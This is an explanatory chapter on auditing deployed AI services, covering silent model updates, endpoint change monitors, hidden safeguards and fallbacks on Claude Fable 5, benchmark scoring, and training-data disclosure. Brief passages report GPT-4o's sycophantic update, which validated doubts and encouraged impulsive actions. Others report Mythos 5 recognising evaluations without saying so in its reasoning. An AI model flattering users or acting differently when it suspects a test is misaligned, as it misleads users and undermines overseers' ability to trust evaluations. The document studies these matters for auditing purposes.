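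OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an update to the weights of GPT-4o in ChatGPT made the model too eager to please, so that it validated users' doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The update had done well in the company's standard evaluations and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update. It did not announce the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

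The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday to limit the damage, then began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Users of "GPT-4o" therefore had three configurations within a week. An auditor who tested every Wednesday would have seen the old model on both 23 April and 30 April and missed the update.

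In 2026 there was a third case, which a monitor on the API could not have caught. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three changes in its coding tool and related products:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning, and told users so in the product. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March, a faulty update began deleting the model's earlier reasoning on every turn in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Anthropic fixed it on 10 April.
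- On 16 April, a new line in the system prompt told the model to keep its answers short. Anthropic removed it on 20 April after a broader set of tests showed a 3% drop on one evaluation.

The API was unaffected throughout, and Anthropic's internal evaluations did not reproduce the problems at first.

### From benchmarks to change monitors

In the best-known early study of change, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a range of tasks. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran exactly as delivered fell from 52% to 10%. Critics replied that part of this drop reflected changed formatting rather than lost ability, because the June version often put formatting marks around its code that stopped it from running. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025)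 also point out that the two versions were publicly identified as different, so the study did not show that a model had changed under a fixed name.

Repeating benchmarks is expensive too. A project called DailyBench tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Newer monitors check only whether the answers have changed, so they need shorter answers and no marking. Gao and colleagues note that Model Equality Testing can detect such changes if the auditor uses an endpoint's earlier answers as the reference.

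*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, which sends an endpoint 800 requests from a fixed set of prompts, each needing only a few tokens. It converts the answers into lists of numbers that represent their content, and these lists together form the endpoint's fingerprint. Every few hours, the monitor takes a new fingerprint and compares it with the first one, using a distance closely related to the MMD. It then shuffles the answers, as in Model Equality Testing, to get a p-value, which is the share of shuffles with a difference at least as large as the real one. The monitor accumulates evidence from successive comparisons. When the total passes a set threshold, it declares a change and makes the latest fingerprint the new baseline.

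The researchers tested the method on their own server, taking a fingerprint every hour. It detected a switch to a different model family, a newer version, different serving software or 8-bit weights at the next fingerprint. A small change in temperature, from 0.7 to 0.6, took 18 fingerprints to detect. A monitor that takes a fingerprint every four hours would need three days to detect that change, and would send about 1.75 million requests a year.

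On live services, the monitor's results for one Kimi model in November 2025 ranged from no changes at its developer, Moonshot, to an alarm at nearly every fingerprint at another provider, DeepInfra. Constant alarms suggest that an endpoint always varies, perhaps because it spreads requests over different machines. This kind of monitor is little use for spotting a single new change at such an endpoint. In December 2025, the monitor flagged the provider Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed.

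**Log probability tracking.** Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens. Because of numerical noise, the method compares averages:

S = (1/n) Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

Here n is the number of different tokens seen, and aᵢ and bᵢ are the average log probabilities of token i in the earlier and later samples. In laboratory tests, this method could detect a change in a model after a single step of further training. Hourly requests at GPT-4.1's prices would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for Model Equality Testing.

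The researchers then tracked 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months. They compared each set of 24 hourly samples with the next 24 and flagged a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. This rule avoids false alarms but makes the method much less sensitive, since an S of 1.0 means token probabilities have typically shifted by a factor of about 2.7. It also delays detection. If a change moved the log probabilities by 1.5 on average, S would not reach 1.0 until about 16 of the 24 later samples came from the changed model.

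Researchers found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models and none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. No provider confirmed any of the changes. Two providers did not reply, and two others declined to give details, although one, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

**Border inputs.** Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues could reach on OpenRouter returned log probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, offer a method called B3IT that needs only text. It looks for prompts on which two tokens are almost tied for first place, then watches how often each one appears at the lowest temperature. If the model gives the two tokens scores z₁ and z₂, the ratio of their probabilities at temperature T is

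p₁/p₂ = exp((z₁ − z₂)/T)

Suppose an update moves the scores of two tied tokens apart by 0.05. The favoured token's share rises from 50% to 51% at a temperature of 1, which is hard to notice, but to over 99% at 0.01, where a few requests are enough to detect the change. The auditor finds prompts with tied tokens by sending many random inputs three times each and keeping those that give more than one answer. This took fewer than 1,500 requests on most of the services tested, and the method costs about a thirtieth as much as other text-only monitors.

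Both of these cheap methods are becoming harder to use on the newest closed models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra returns no log probabilities and does not let customers set the temperature. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* page says the temperature on Bedrock must be 1.0 or unset. Stability Monitor can work at a fixed temperature, but 800 short requests may not be cheap on Fable 5 because it always reasons before it answers.

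All three monitors can also miss changes that affect only some subjects. A prompt containing only the letter "x" will never trigger a biology classifier, and a fixed set of general prompts may never reach the invented assistant's model C. The auditor should therefore add some of the audit's own questions, including some near the line between an answer and a refusal, and record which ones the service blocks.

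### How often to test

Frequent tests catch short-lived changes but raise more false alarms. If nothing has changed and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n tests at significance level α is

1 − (1 − α)ⁿ

If an auditor tests an unchanged service every week at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. The auditor should expect two or three a year. To keep the chance of any false alarm during the year to 5%, the auditor needs to run each test at a level of 1 − 0.95^(1/52), or about 0.1%.

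| Schedule | Tests a year | Yearly risk at 5% per test | Level per test for a 5% yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 12 | 46% | 0.43% |
| Weekly | 52 | 93% | 0.10% |
| Daily | 365 | over 99.9% | 0.014% |
| Hourly | 8,760 | over 99.9% | 0.0006% |

Each channel needs its own tests, so an auditor who checks four channels every week runs 208 tests a year and needs a significance level of about 0.025% for each. A shuffling test at the 0.1% level needs well over 1,000 shuffles, because with only 100 shuffles the smallest p-value above zero is 1%.

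The stricter level makes real changes harder to detect. By the sample-size formula used earlier for dilution, keeping 80% power at 0.1% takes about 2.2 times as many answers as at 5%. Auditors can use fewer answers by testing every week at 5% and, after an alarm, testing again at 2% with fresh answers. If the two tests are independent, chance alone will trigger both only 0.1% of the time. But a real change must also trigger both tests to be detected, so if each has 80% power, the pair has 64%.

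Weekly tests are rarely fully independent, because auditors tend to compare every new batch with the same baseline. An unusual baseline can cause a run of false alarms. Setting the significance threshold for each test at 5% divided by the number of tests per year (0.096% for weekly tests) still keeps the yearly risk of any false alarm at or below 5%.

Stability Monitor uses e-values to handle repeated testing. An e-value is a score that averages at most 1 when nothing has changed and tends to grow when something has. If each new score averages at most 1 regardless of the earlier scores, the auditor can keep a running product of them, and the chance that this product ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the auditor checks. That condition can fail when the scores share a baseline. Leshin and colleagues do not report how often their monitor raises false alarms over a long period.

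### What to do after an alarm

An alarm means that the answers have probably changed, but the audit's findings may still be true. Parasail's new hardware might not affect how often a model gives harmful advice, while the GPT-4o update could easily have affected it. The auditor should look for a notice from the company, check whether the change appears on every channel, and mark the findings as suspended until a rerun of part of the audit supports them.

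The rerun needs enough questions to distinguish a real change from chance. Suppose the November audit of the invented assistant found 100 harmful answers to 10,000 questions, a rate of 1%. If the auditor repeats 1,000 of the questions and the rate is still 1%, the rerun will usually produce between 4 and 17 harmful answers. A rise to 1.5% would give about 15, which is within that range, so the auditor would need several thousand questions to detect it reliably.

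## Measuring behaviour when requests may be rerouted or weakened

If an auditor reports that an AI assistant gives harmful answers to 1% of questions, that figure is an average over every model that answered and every safeguard that intervened. It can be accurate for the service as a whole without matching the rate of any single model. An auditor who plans for this can often learn which part of the service is failing without sending more questions.

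### How one score combines several models

If a service divides its requests among several models, its failure rate is

F = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + …

where w is the share of requests that a model answers and f is its failure rate on those requests. Suppose model C fails on 10% of its requests, and A and B fail on 0.1% of theirs. Out of 10,000 typical requests, the auditor should expect these failures:

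| Model | Requests | Failure rate | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8,000 | 0.1% | 8 |
| B | 1,800 | 0.1% | 1.8 |
| C | 200 | 10% | 20 |
| Whole assistant | 10,000 | about 0.3% | 29.8 |

C answers one request in 50 but causes two thirds of the failures. If the company saw only the overall rate, it might spend months improving A, its busiest model, which could remove at most 27% of the failures.

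C's failures are also hard to find. A random request has a 2% chance of reaching C and then a 10% chance of failing, so each request has a 0.2% chance of revealing a C failure. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the auditor needs about 1,500 random requests. If the auditor could query C directly, 29 would be enough.

Even then, the auditor would not know which failures came from C, because the assistant doesn't label its answers. Those 1,500 requests should produce about three failures from C and one or two from A and B. Measuring C's failure rate to within three percentage points would take about 380 answers known to come from C. Getting that many through the assistant would take about 19,000 random requests and some way of recognizing C's answers.

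### Why topic-based routing makes random sampling worse

The figure of 1,500 assumes that the auditor's questions reach C as often as other users' questions do. If the router chooses by topic, this may be far from true. Suppose the secret rule sends all legal questions to C and nothing else. Legal questions make up 2% of what users ask, but the auditor's own set of questions may contain more or fewer:

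| Legal questions in the auditor's set | Questions needed for a 95% chance of seeing a C failure |
|---|---|
| 100% | 29 |
| 20% | about 150 |
| 2% | about 1,500 |
| 0.2% | about 15,000 |
| None | No number is enough |

Even with a perfect random sample of real traffic, an auditor would spend 98% of the budget on questions that never reach C. Many important topics make up less than 2% of traffic. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week, in which about 0.51% of US conversations in the Claude app were about elections or voting. A random sample of 1,000 US conversations in the app would include about five on this subject, and an auditor would need to sample about 78,000 to collect 400.

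The usual remedy is stratified sampling, in which the auditor asks a fixed number of questions on each of several topics and reports a separate failure rate for each topic. With 400 questions on each of five topics, the auditor of the invented assistant should expect about 40 failures on legal questions and no more than one or two on any other topic. The auditor can tell from this pattern that the problem is with legal questions, even without knowing that C exists.

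To get an overall rate, the auditor has to weight each topic by its share of real traffic. Here that gives 0.02 × 10% + 0.98 × 0.1%, or about 0.3%. A plain average of the five topics would give 2.1%, seven times too high. Outsiders seldom know the true shares, and when they don't, it is better to publish only the topic rates.

Stratified sampling only helps with divisions the auditor thought of. Routing may also depend on a question's length, its language, the tools it needs or the type of account, so the audit should vary these as well. If routing depends on the account, extra questions from the same account add little, and an auditor with ten accounts would have a sample of ten, however many questions they send from each.

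### The hidden safeguards on Claude Fable 5

Safeguards affect a score much as routing does, because they replace some answers with others. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers that passed risky cybersecurity and biology requests to Claude Opus 4.8 and told the user about the switch. For requests about frontier AI development, such as building the infrastructure used to train large models, Anthropic instead used safeguards that let Fable answer, but less effectively. In the original system card, a 319-page document on the model's tests and safeguards, Anthropic wrote that the safeguards for these requests "will not be visible to the user". Willison (2026) highlighted this passage the next day.

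According to the excerpt in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic planned to weaken answers by modifying the prompt, adding steering vectors (numbers that push a model's internal state in a chosen direction), or training a small number of extra weights. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. At that rate, a random sample from all of Fable's traffic would have needed about 10,000 requests to have a 95% chance of including at least one weakened answer. Nothing in the answer would have shown that it had been weakened.

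Evaluators objected, among them Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how people test AI. They could no longer tell whether Fable had failed at a task or whether a safeguard had stopped it from succeeding. The formula for a service with one safeguard shows why this matters:

F = (1 − b)f₁ + bf₂

Let b be the share of requests that the safeguard affects, f₁ the failure rate on the other requests, and f₂ the failure rate on the affected ones. Suppose an evaluator finds that Fable fails on 52% of a set of AI research tasks. The model may fail that often without the safeguard ever acting. Or it may normally fail on 40% of the tasks, with the safeguard acting on 30% of them and raising the failure rate on those to 80%, which also gives 52% overall. If the safeguard is hidden, the evaluator has one measurement and three unknowns. If it is visible, the evaluator can see which requests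 it affected, and so can calculate b and measure the two failure rates separately.

Other critics were more concerned with access and power than with measurement. Goldman (2026) quotes the open-model researcher Nathan Lambert in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Lambert found it "appalling" to lose access for his work in this way. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI argued that Anthropic was still using its best model for frontier research while hindering others, which would increase the imbalance of power.

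According to the revised Anthropic *System Card* (2026), the company restricted these requests because it worries about speeding up other developers who may build equally dangerous systems without comparable safeguards. It hid the restriction because it did not want to give an advantage to those most willing to break its terms, which already forbid using Claude to develop competing models.

In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's reason for hiding the safeguard. People can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic said it could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly and release it quickly, with very few false positives (harmless requests treated as forbidden).

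That argument has some merit, but users could not check it. Someone who received a weakened answer by mistake had no reason to report it, so complaints would have been a poor measure of how often this happened.

Anthropic backed down almost at once. By 10 June it had apologized and told Fortune that it had made "the wrong tradeoff". The system card's changelog records the new policy on 11 June, under which these requests would visibly fall back to an Opus model. Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers, and it acknowledges in its developer documentation that harmless machine-learning work can trigger the block. By September, its help page listed frontier AI development among the categories with the lowest false-positive rates, but gave no figures.

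The episode also shows that a company could change how a served system behaves without telling anyone. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* points out that Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out how the model should behave, requires it to be open about any way it is not helping fully. The hidden safeguards worked against this openness in the served system, while the training goals stayed the same. An auditor who had read the constitution, or tested the model without the safeguards, would have misjudged what some customers received.

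### What a fallback leaves in the record

Fable's fallbacks now leave a record, but its form depends on how the auditor reaches the model. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for developers from June 2026, and the company's later help page describe these cases:

| Where the auditor tests | What happens after a block | What the auditor sees |
|---|---|---|
| Claude apps, default settings | An Opus model usually answers | A notice, and a label naming the model |
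| Claude apps, automatic switching turned off | The conversation pauses | A blocked request and no answer |
| API, default settings | No model answers | A refusal code, usually with a category such as "bio" |
| API, with fallback set up | A second model answers | The model's name, a marker at the handoff, and a usage record for each attempt |
| API, later turn after a fallback | The second model may answer directly | The model's name and a usage record, but no marker |

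The usage record is the most useful of these for an audit. It lists every attempt to answer a request, along with the model that made the attempt and the number of tokens used. If Fable declines and Opus answers, the record has one entry for each model.

The case in the last row of the table can cause miscounting. For about an hour after a conversation falls back, the API can send later turns straight to the model that took over. This avoids an attempt that Fable's classifiers would probably block again. Those later turns carry no marker because no model declined them. Suppose the classifier blocks the third turn of a ten-turn conversation and Opus answers from then on. An auditor who counts markers would find one fallback, but the usage records would show that Opus wrote eight of the ten answers.

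Anthropic describes this memory as "best-effort", so the service may also try Fable again at any time. In the June version, the memory applied only when the API returned each answer whole rather than streaming it word by word. Single questions in fresh conversations are easier to interpret, but they don't show what happens when people keep talking after a block.

When a classifier stops Fable partway through a streamed answer, Opus continues from the text already on the screen. Fable's name appears at the start of the stream, but Opus's appears only in the handoff marker and the final usage record. Without streaming, the API discards Fable's partial text and Opus starts again. The same question can therefore produce an answer by both models in a test with streaming and an answer entirely by Opus in a test without it.

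The model that answers rerouted requests has also changed. In June it was Opus 4.8 for every category. The current help page lists Opus 5 for biology, chemistry and frontier AI development, and Opus 4.8 for offensive cybersecurity. An audit report should name both the model requested and the model that takes over.

### How Inspect logs fallbacks

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, develops Inspect, a widely used tool for running evaluations. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* explains how Inspect handles these records. For each answer, Inspect saves the requested model, the model that answered, and Anthropic's list of attempts. The results show the total number of fallbacks for each test question, so the evaluator can filter out questions that a second model answered. Inspect also records later turns that go straight to the second model, with an empty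 list of handoffs to show that nothing was declined.

Inspect's default treatment of refusals needs more care because, unless the evaluator has set up a fallback, the tool passes a refusal on for marking as an ordinary answer, and it typically scores zero. UK AISI warns that this is "indistinguishable from a genuine failure of the task". An evaluator who looks only at the scores would face the problem that Kapoor and others complained about, although here the log records the refusal.

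Evaluators can set Inspect to report each refusal as an error instead. By default, the first error stops the whole evaluation, so they also need a setting that makes Inspect record the error and continue.

Even a careful log won't show which category of safeguard blocked the first model if a second model then answered successfully, because the API does not report it. An auditor who wants to know whether biology or cybersecurity classifiers caused the blocks has to run the questions without a fallback. The fallback option works only on Anthropic's own API. Inspect ignores it, with a warning, on Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure, so the same test could score lower there just because no second model answered.

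### Scoring the questions a safeguard blocks

Evaluators who tested Fable 5 in June had to decide how to score blocked questions, and their choice could greatly change its rank. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI, a company that runs benchmarks, published two sets of scores. One included the answers that Opus 4.8 gave after a block, and the other counted every block as a failure. The choice made little difference on the company's overall index, where Fable scored 75.14% with the Opus answers and 74.92% without them. But on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable ranked second with the Opus answers (93.18%) and 94th without them (55.56%).

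Fable scored 55.56% on GPQA by itself and 93.18% when Opus answered the questions that the classifiers blocked. If the classifiers blocked the same questions in both cases, the difference of 37.6 points is the share of all questions that Opus answered correctly after a block. The classifiers therefore blocked at least 38% of the questions, and at most 44%, because Fable answered 56% correctly by itself. Of the questions it was allowed to answer, Fable got between 89% and 100% right. The 55.56% score is therefore a poor measure of Fable's knowledge of science, and Opus wrote roughly two fifths of the answers behind the 93.18% score.

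Directly comparing results on blocked and unblocked requests can also mislead. On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks for AI agents, Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, while the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that the safeguards diverted to Opus. The two groups contained different tasks, so the gap does not measure the difference between the models.

The published figures are also hard to reconcile. The evaluators reported that Fable refused about 35% of tasks and had a combined pass rate of 22.0%. If 35% of the tasks had gone to Opus, the combined rate would have been about 21%. A rate of 22.0% implies that only about 15% went to Opus. "Refused" and "diverted" may have meant different things, and a table of how many tasks fell into each group would have resolved the question.

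The right way to score blocked questions depends on what the score is for. Someone choosing a product wants to know what customers receive, so the fallback model's answers should count. An audit of Fable alone should exclude those answers and treat Fable's ability on the blocked questions as unknown. An auditor can serve both purposes by reporting the share of questions blocked, the score with fallback, and the score on the questions Fable answered. The auditor should also report the test date, because Anthropic keeps retuning its classifiers.

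Audits of harmful answers have the opposite problem, because a block looks like a success. Suppose an auditor sends 1,000 dangerous questions, the classifier stops 990, and the model gives harmful answers to five of the remaining ten. The service's rate of harmful answers is 0.5%, but the model's rate on the questions that reached it is 50%. If the auditor reported only the first figure, readers might conclude that the model was safe and not realize how much the result depended on the classifier. The test should also include harmless questions on the same subjects, because a classifier that blocked everything would also stop every dangerous question.

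### Consumer apps and developer interfaces

Researchers often test through an API because it is faster, but the public mostly uses apps, which can behave differently. This difference can leave a finding open to challenge, as happened in a dispute before the US midterm elections. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Google's AI search features. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports that the test had collected 151,872 answers about 63 close races by late October. The researchers used Google's autocomplete suggestions, word for word, as their questions.

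In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong on a stated fact. The researchers judged that 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example by making them miss a deadline. According to Gardner, about a third of Claude's answers, a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's were outdated or wrong.

In NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026), Anthropic responded that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it had obtained comparable results on the web. Meta made a similar objection in 2024, calling an election test "meaningless". CBS News reported that the testers had used Llama 2, a model for developers, and that Meta said its consumer product mostly directed people to authoritative sources when given the same prompts.

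The nonprofit's reply weakens Anthropic's objection, but "comparable" could still hide a moderate difference. Gardner gives one error rate per product and does not separate the interfaces. A paired test would answer the question better. The auditor sends each question to both interfaces on the same day and looks at the questions on which only one of them was wrong. If x questions are wrong only through the API and y only in the app, the test statistic (McNemar's test) is

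(x − y)² / (x + y)

Suppose an auditor sends the same 400 questions through a service's API and its app. Both get 93 wrong, the API alone gets another 40 wrong, and the app alone gets another 20 wrong. The error rates are 33% for the API and 28% for the app. McNemar's statistic is (40 − 20)²/(40 + 20), or 6.7. A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If the auditor had used different questions for each interface and found the same two rates, the difference would not have been significant, because one set of questions might have been harder than the other.

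The two sides could then agree on how much the interface matters but might still disagree on which result to publish. The app result is the relevant one for voters. The API result matters to anyone who uses another company's product built on Claude, which may lack the safeguards in Anthropic's app.

A result from the same study illustrates why blocks need their own category. In Spanish, 32% of voting questions ended in "a refusal, an error or no answer", compared with 14% for the same questions in English. Because the count combines all three outcomes, it cannot show what caused the gap.

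### Benchmark entries that differ from the released model

A published score that an auditor relies on may also belong to a different version of the model. In April 2025 Meta advertised a high rank for Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena, a site where users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The entry, which ranked second, was an experimental version tuned for conversation. Meta had mentioned this version in its announcement but did not release it. The version that people could download ranked 32nd when LMArena added it. LMArena changed its policies and said that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was a customized model.

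Companies can avoid this confusion by stating which configuration they tested. The Fable 5 system card covers two forms of one model. Fable 5 has extra safeguards, while Mythos 5 lacks some of them and was available only to approved partners. Anthropic states which form each test used, and notes that Fable performs about as well as Opus 4.8 where its safeguards intervene. A reader who uses a Mythos score to compare public products would still be describing something that most customers cannot buy.

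In some of the tests, experts assessing biological and chemical risks used a third version, an earlier "helpful-only" model. Anthropic expected its abilities to be similar to those of the final model but did not compare the two directly. A more compliant model makes sense for these tests because refusals could hide a dangerous ability, but its answers are not evidence of how the public version behaves.

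### Special treatment of test traffic

Even when an auditor has the right version and interface, a company may treat the auditor's requests differently from other people's. It can often recognize them from a registered account, an unusual volume of requests or a well-known set of questions. The hidden Fable safeguards show that a company can weaken a narrow class of answers without any visible sign, and similar methods could in principle improve the answers that auditors see. There is no evidence that Anthropic aimed those safeguards at evaluators, although evaluations of AI research skills could have triggered them. Manipulation would also be hard to detect. In the experiment by Goyal and colleagues described earlier, probes that used only yes-or-no answers did no better than guessing.

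Models may also behave differently when something in a prompt suggests a test. In the system card, Anthropic reports "significant" rates of evaluation awareness in Mythos 5, where the model represented its situation as a test, sometimes without mentioning this in its written reasoning. It also found that the model reasoned less often about how a grader would judge its work in deployment than in training. When researchers suppressed that awareness inside the model, its communication style changed in coding tasks. These findings are a reason to doubt that results from obvious tests carry over unchanged to ordinary use, though they don't prove that the model is safer in tests than in use.

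Developers can investigate whether a service responds differently to tests than to ordinary requests by altering the model's internal state and rerunning the test. Outsiders with black-box access can use questions that resemble ordinary requests, including spelling mistakes and irrelevant details, and compare the results with those from a standard benchmark on the same subject. A difference would suggest that the service responds differently to tests, though the two sets of questions may also differ in difficulty.

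An auditor can check for special treatment by the company by sending the same questions from known test accounts and from ordinary accounts that the company cannot link to the audit, if the terms or a safe harbour allow it. Small differences take many questions to detect. If known accounts receive harmful answers to 0.5% of questions and other accounts to 1%, the auditor needs about 4,700 questions from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level.

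Keeping test questions private helps, but running them on a company's model exposes them to the company. Anthropic required Fable 5 users to let it keep prompts and answers for 30 days. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluation on those terms because it would have had to hand over its private questions. It offered to publish results if it could test the model without doing so.

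## Finding out what a closed model was trained on

An auditor who sends private test questions to a company's model has no simple way to tell whether the company later trains on them. The rest of a closed model's training data is just as hard to check. Outsiders can read what the developer publishes, test the model for signs of particular texts, or wait for a lawsuit to make internal records public.

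### What developers must publish in the EU

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Models already on the EU market by then have until August 2027. Developers fill in a form, which the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out:

| Subject | What the developer must disclose | What readers still can't tell |
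|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | One of three bands: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more | The real size, since the middle band covers a 10,000-fold range |
| Public datasets | The name of each one that makes up over 3% of the public data of its type | The names of smaller datasets |
| Scraped websites | The crawlers used, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content (fewer for small companies) | Whether a smaller site is in the data, and which pages |
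| Licensed data | Whether the developer has licences, and for what type of content | Who sold what |
| User data | Whether the developer trained on conversations or on data from its other services | Whose data, and how much |
| AI-generated data | The names of any models on the market that produced it, and a description of any others | What the generated text contains |

The Commission does not require a list of individual works, because the Act asks only for a summary and developers have trade secrets to protect. If the summary doesn't list a website, the Commission recommends that the developer tell rightsholders on request whether it used the site's content. Developers don't have to answer, but an auditor working for a publisher should ask. A company that modifies another company's model has to name the original, which could expose an undisclosed base model like the one behind Cursor's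 Composer 2.

### How well developers comply

In January 2026, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found no public summaries of training content from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. It found four from smaller developers and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4. On 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rule requiring these summaries, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By early December, the Dublin research group behind the study, the AI Accountability Lab, had listed 80 summaries on its website *GPAI Training Transparency*. It also listed 46 models that seemed to need a summary but for which the researchers could find none.

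Most large developers got middling grades or worse. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra received a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, while the summary for the small Pleias models received an A+ for both. The researchers graded more strictly than the law by treating optional fields as compulsory, so a low grade alone is not evidence of a violation.

However, some of the missing information is required. According to AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), no developer had listed the websites it crawled. Most mentioned Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but didn't give the version, so readers could not look up which pages that version contained.

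In its Phi-4 document, Microsoft answered a question about whether it had trained the model on public data by saying that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". Readers learn nothing about the data from this answer. Blankvoort and colleagues were unsure whether Microsoft meant the document as its official summary, and the company's more recent summaries have scored better.

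The AI Office is investigating compliance, according to the AI Accountability Lab. In *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts*, Borak (2026) reported that the office was expected to take up safety and security issues first. Even full enforcement would not show an author whether a model was trained on a particular book, because the office checks that developers have completed the form properly but does not check individual works.

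### California's law and the challenge to it

California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers to publish a high-level summary of the datasets used to train generative AI systems released since January 2022. The summary must include 12 categories of information, by the law firm Goodwin's count (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic described their data broadly in their first disclosures and gave no details of specific datasets, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026).

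Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block California's training data transparency law, AB 2013, arguing that training datasets are trade secrets, "valuable precisely because they are not public" (Bloomberg Law, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025). In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues, criticizing xAI's reliance on "generalizations and hypotheticals" (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026). Loring (2026), a lawyer, points out that the judge did not find the law constitutional, only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. xAI appealed, and CAIDP, an advocacy group that supports the law, expected a decision later in 2026 (*Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*).

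### Membership inference

If the developer doesn't list its texts, an auditor can look for signs of them in the model's behaviour. Membership inference, as Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, defined it, means using black-box access to determine whether a given record was in a model's training data. The auditor gives each text a score, usually based on the model's loss:

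loss = −(1/n) Σ log p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens)

Here n is the number of tokens in the text. A low loss means the model gives the text a high probability, perhaps because the developer trained the model on it. The auditor flags every text with a loss below a chosen threshold.

The true-positive rate is the probability that the test flags a text that was in the training data, and the false-positive rate is the probability that it flags one that was not. Suppose an auditor has 1,000 articles and expects 10% of them to be in the data. With a true-positive rate of 30% and a false-positive rate of 1%, the test flags 30 of the 100 articles in the data and 9 of the other 900. A flagged article therefore has a 77% chance (30/39) of having been in the data.

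That figure depends heavily on the false-positive rate:

| False-positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Probability that a flagged article was in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30 | 9 | 77% |
| 5% | 30 | 45 | 40% |
| 10% | 30 | 90 | 25% |
| 30% | 30 | 270 | 10% |

In the last row, the test is worthless because the auditor's estimate stays at 10% after a flag. The auditor also learns little when a text isn't flagged, whatever the false-positive rate. Even at a rate of 1%, an unflagged article has a 7% chance of being in the data.

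### Why the false-positive rate is usually unknown

To measure the false-positive rate for an article, the auditor would need to know how the model would score the article if the developer had left it out of the training data. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that this is impossible for a closed model, because outsiders don't know the rest of the training data or the exact training method. Even if they did, retraining a large model many times would cost too much.

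To test whether a closed model was trained on certain articles, researchers most often compare them with articles published after its training ended, which can't have been in the data. But newer articles mention new events and people, so the model may predict their text less accurately than that of older articles even if it was trained on neither. An auditor could mistake this effect of age for evidence that the model was trained on the older articles.

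Comparing articles from just before and just after the end of training reduces this problem but creates others. The developer may have last collected a newspaper's articles a year before training ended, so none of the tested articles could be in the data. The published end date may also be wrong. A low false positive rate on these articles may not hold for older ones.

Another approach compares the probability a model assigns to a published text with the probability it assigns to drafts the author never released. Zhang and colleagues use an imaginary example to show how this can go wrong. In it, J. K. Rowling picks her hero's name at random and could equally have chosen "Leo Osborne", and a developer removes every excerpt of the Harry Potter books from its training data. The model would still assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter" than to "Leo Osborne", because reviews, fan sites and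 encyclopedias use the published name. The test would therefore flag a book that the developer had deliberately left out.

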